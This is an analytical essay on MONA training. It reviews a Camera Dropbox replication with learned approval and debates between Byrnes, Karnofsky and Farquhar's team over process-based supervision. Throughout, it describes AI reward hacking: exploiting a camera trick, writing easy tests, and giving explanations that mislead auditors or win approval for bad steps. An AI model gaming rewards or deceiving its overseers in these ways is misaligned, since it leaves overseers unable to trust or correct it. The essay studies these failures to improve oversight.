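The approval in Camera Dropbox was calculated from how well an ideal player would do from each position, which is more accurate than anything real overseers have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this calculation with two simple models trained on sampled moves. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to the camera trick. The difference between the two estimates was used as the approval.

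| Training | Used the camera trick | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original experiment. Heath checked those data but didn't repeat the full training, so these rows aren't an independent replication. The agent in the last row had little opportunity to cheat because it could hardly play. In about 88% of trials, it neither used the trick nor did the task properly.

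The new agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. With more training, the agent might learn the task, or it might learn to exploit errors in the learned approval. The approval models also needed labelled examples of the camera trick, so somebody had to know about the trick already, but MONA is attractive mainly because it might prevent tricks nobody has identified.

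### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes criticised essentially the same idea in 2023, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*. In the discussion of a post by Farquhar and colleagues, one of them confirmed that MONA was the same as the proposal Byrnes had described. One of his objections is that an AI trained this way may be unable to do much useful work. It learns to make its next step look good to an auditor, so the auditor has to know which steps would advance the project.

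Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper the steel in its bolts. This might be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design closely can't tell it from thousands of similar questions that wouldn't help. To judge well, the auditor might have to redo much of the project.

Byrnes expects particular trouble with steps meant to gather information. For example, an AI might propose spending $225 on a laser safety standard, saying it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The auditor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but the AI may already know the answer. Training rewards the AI for proposals that seem likely to resolve its uncertainty, whether or not they do.

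Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA has a drawback, and they don't recommend it for current systems, whose reward hacking they think developers can still detect and correct. They consider it more suitable for systems far more capable than people, where a plan that nobody understands could do serious harm. They point out that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so the overseer needn't be as capable as the AI.

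They proved a limited version of this. Suppose the overseer's approval of each possible action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after taking it. A model that always takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval will then earn at least as much on average as the expert. But the proof assumes accurate approval, which Byrnes doubts an auditor could give without knowing the project. It also measures success by the reward, which may be wrong.

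The AI could give the overseer some of the missing knowledge by explaining each step. This might let the AI use strategies the overseer would never have thought of. The researchers acknowledge that explanations also make it easier for the AI to win approval for a bad step, because they can mislead the overseer.

In Karnofsky's version of the proposal, an AI could think for five hours before proposing a step, as long as it had no access to the internet or to people during that time. Byrnes's complaint that people judge only the outcome of unseen thinking applies here too. Byrnes expects such training to reward proposals that look better than they are, and eventually explanations that mislead the auditor.

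Karnofsky replied that making proposals look too good isn't the kind of behaviour that would lead an AI to escape human control, and Byrnes accepted this. The reply is reasonable as a point about catastrophe, but it doesn't make approval a better guide to what the AI will do in a new situation. Someone who has seen only persuasive proposals may still be unable to predict that.

A reader of the MONA post raised a similar worry, that the AI would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. One of the researchers expected such an AI to be inefficient but not useless. If it clicks on the wrong link while booking a restaurant, the overseer can approve going back at the next step. Another reply was that it's easier to fool a person about the result of weeks of work than about a single step. This seems likely for a step like clicking on a link, but Wen and colleagues found that people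 often misjudged a single program after ten minutes of study.

The two sides disagree more about Byrnes's worry that an AI may come to care about the long-run effects it has to predict. Training would discourage any goal that made the AI give up approval now for something later. But it could strengthen a long-term goal that usually helps the AI win approval, and that goal might stop helping only under very different conditions. Karnofsky thinks this is possible but noticeably less likely than harm from rewarding an AI for unintended outcomes. Byrnes assumes that future AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does, and cautions that the objections may not apply to systems built on language models.

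### MONA under changed conditions

The experiments mainly show that MONA can prevent one kind of failure during training. In the coding environment and Camera Dropbox, the researchers compared measured reward with a better measure of success on the same kind of task. They did not test how the models would behave if the task changed. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning could have kept writing easy tests for every new problem, which would be a predictable failure.

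Only the loan experiment, in which the researchers changed the applicants' nationality, tested a change to something the models might rely on. The MONA model performed more steadily there because it hadn't learned to use nationality. This is a real but narrow advantage under distribution shift.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA should make a model's long-term plans more predictable, because it gives the model an incentive to use only strategies that make sense to people. They didn't test this by asking anyone to forecast what the trained models would do. People also didn't approve the individual steps in these experiments. A language model scored the tests and the rewritten applications, following the researchers' instructions, and the approval in the game came from a calculation. The results are therefore stronger evidence for removing later rewards from the training of earlier steps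 than for human endorsement.

MONA also allows a model to learn shortcuts within a step. In the second step of the loan task, the model still learned from whether its decision was correct. If applicants in one occupation had always qualified for loans in the training data, the model could have learned to approve them because of their occupation. The monitor checked only for nationality, so the rewritten application could have stated the occupation openly. The model would then have failed when the link between occupation and repayment changed.
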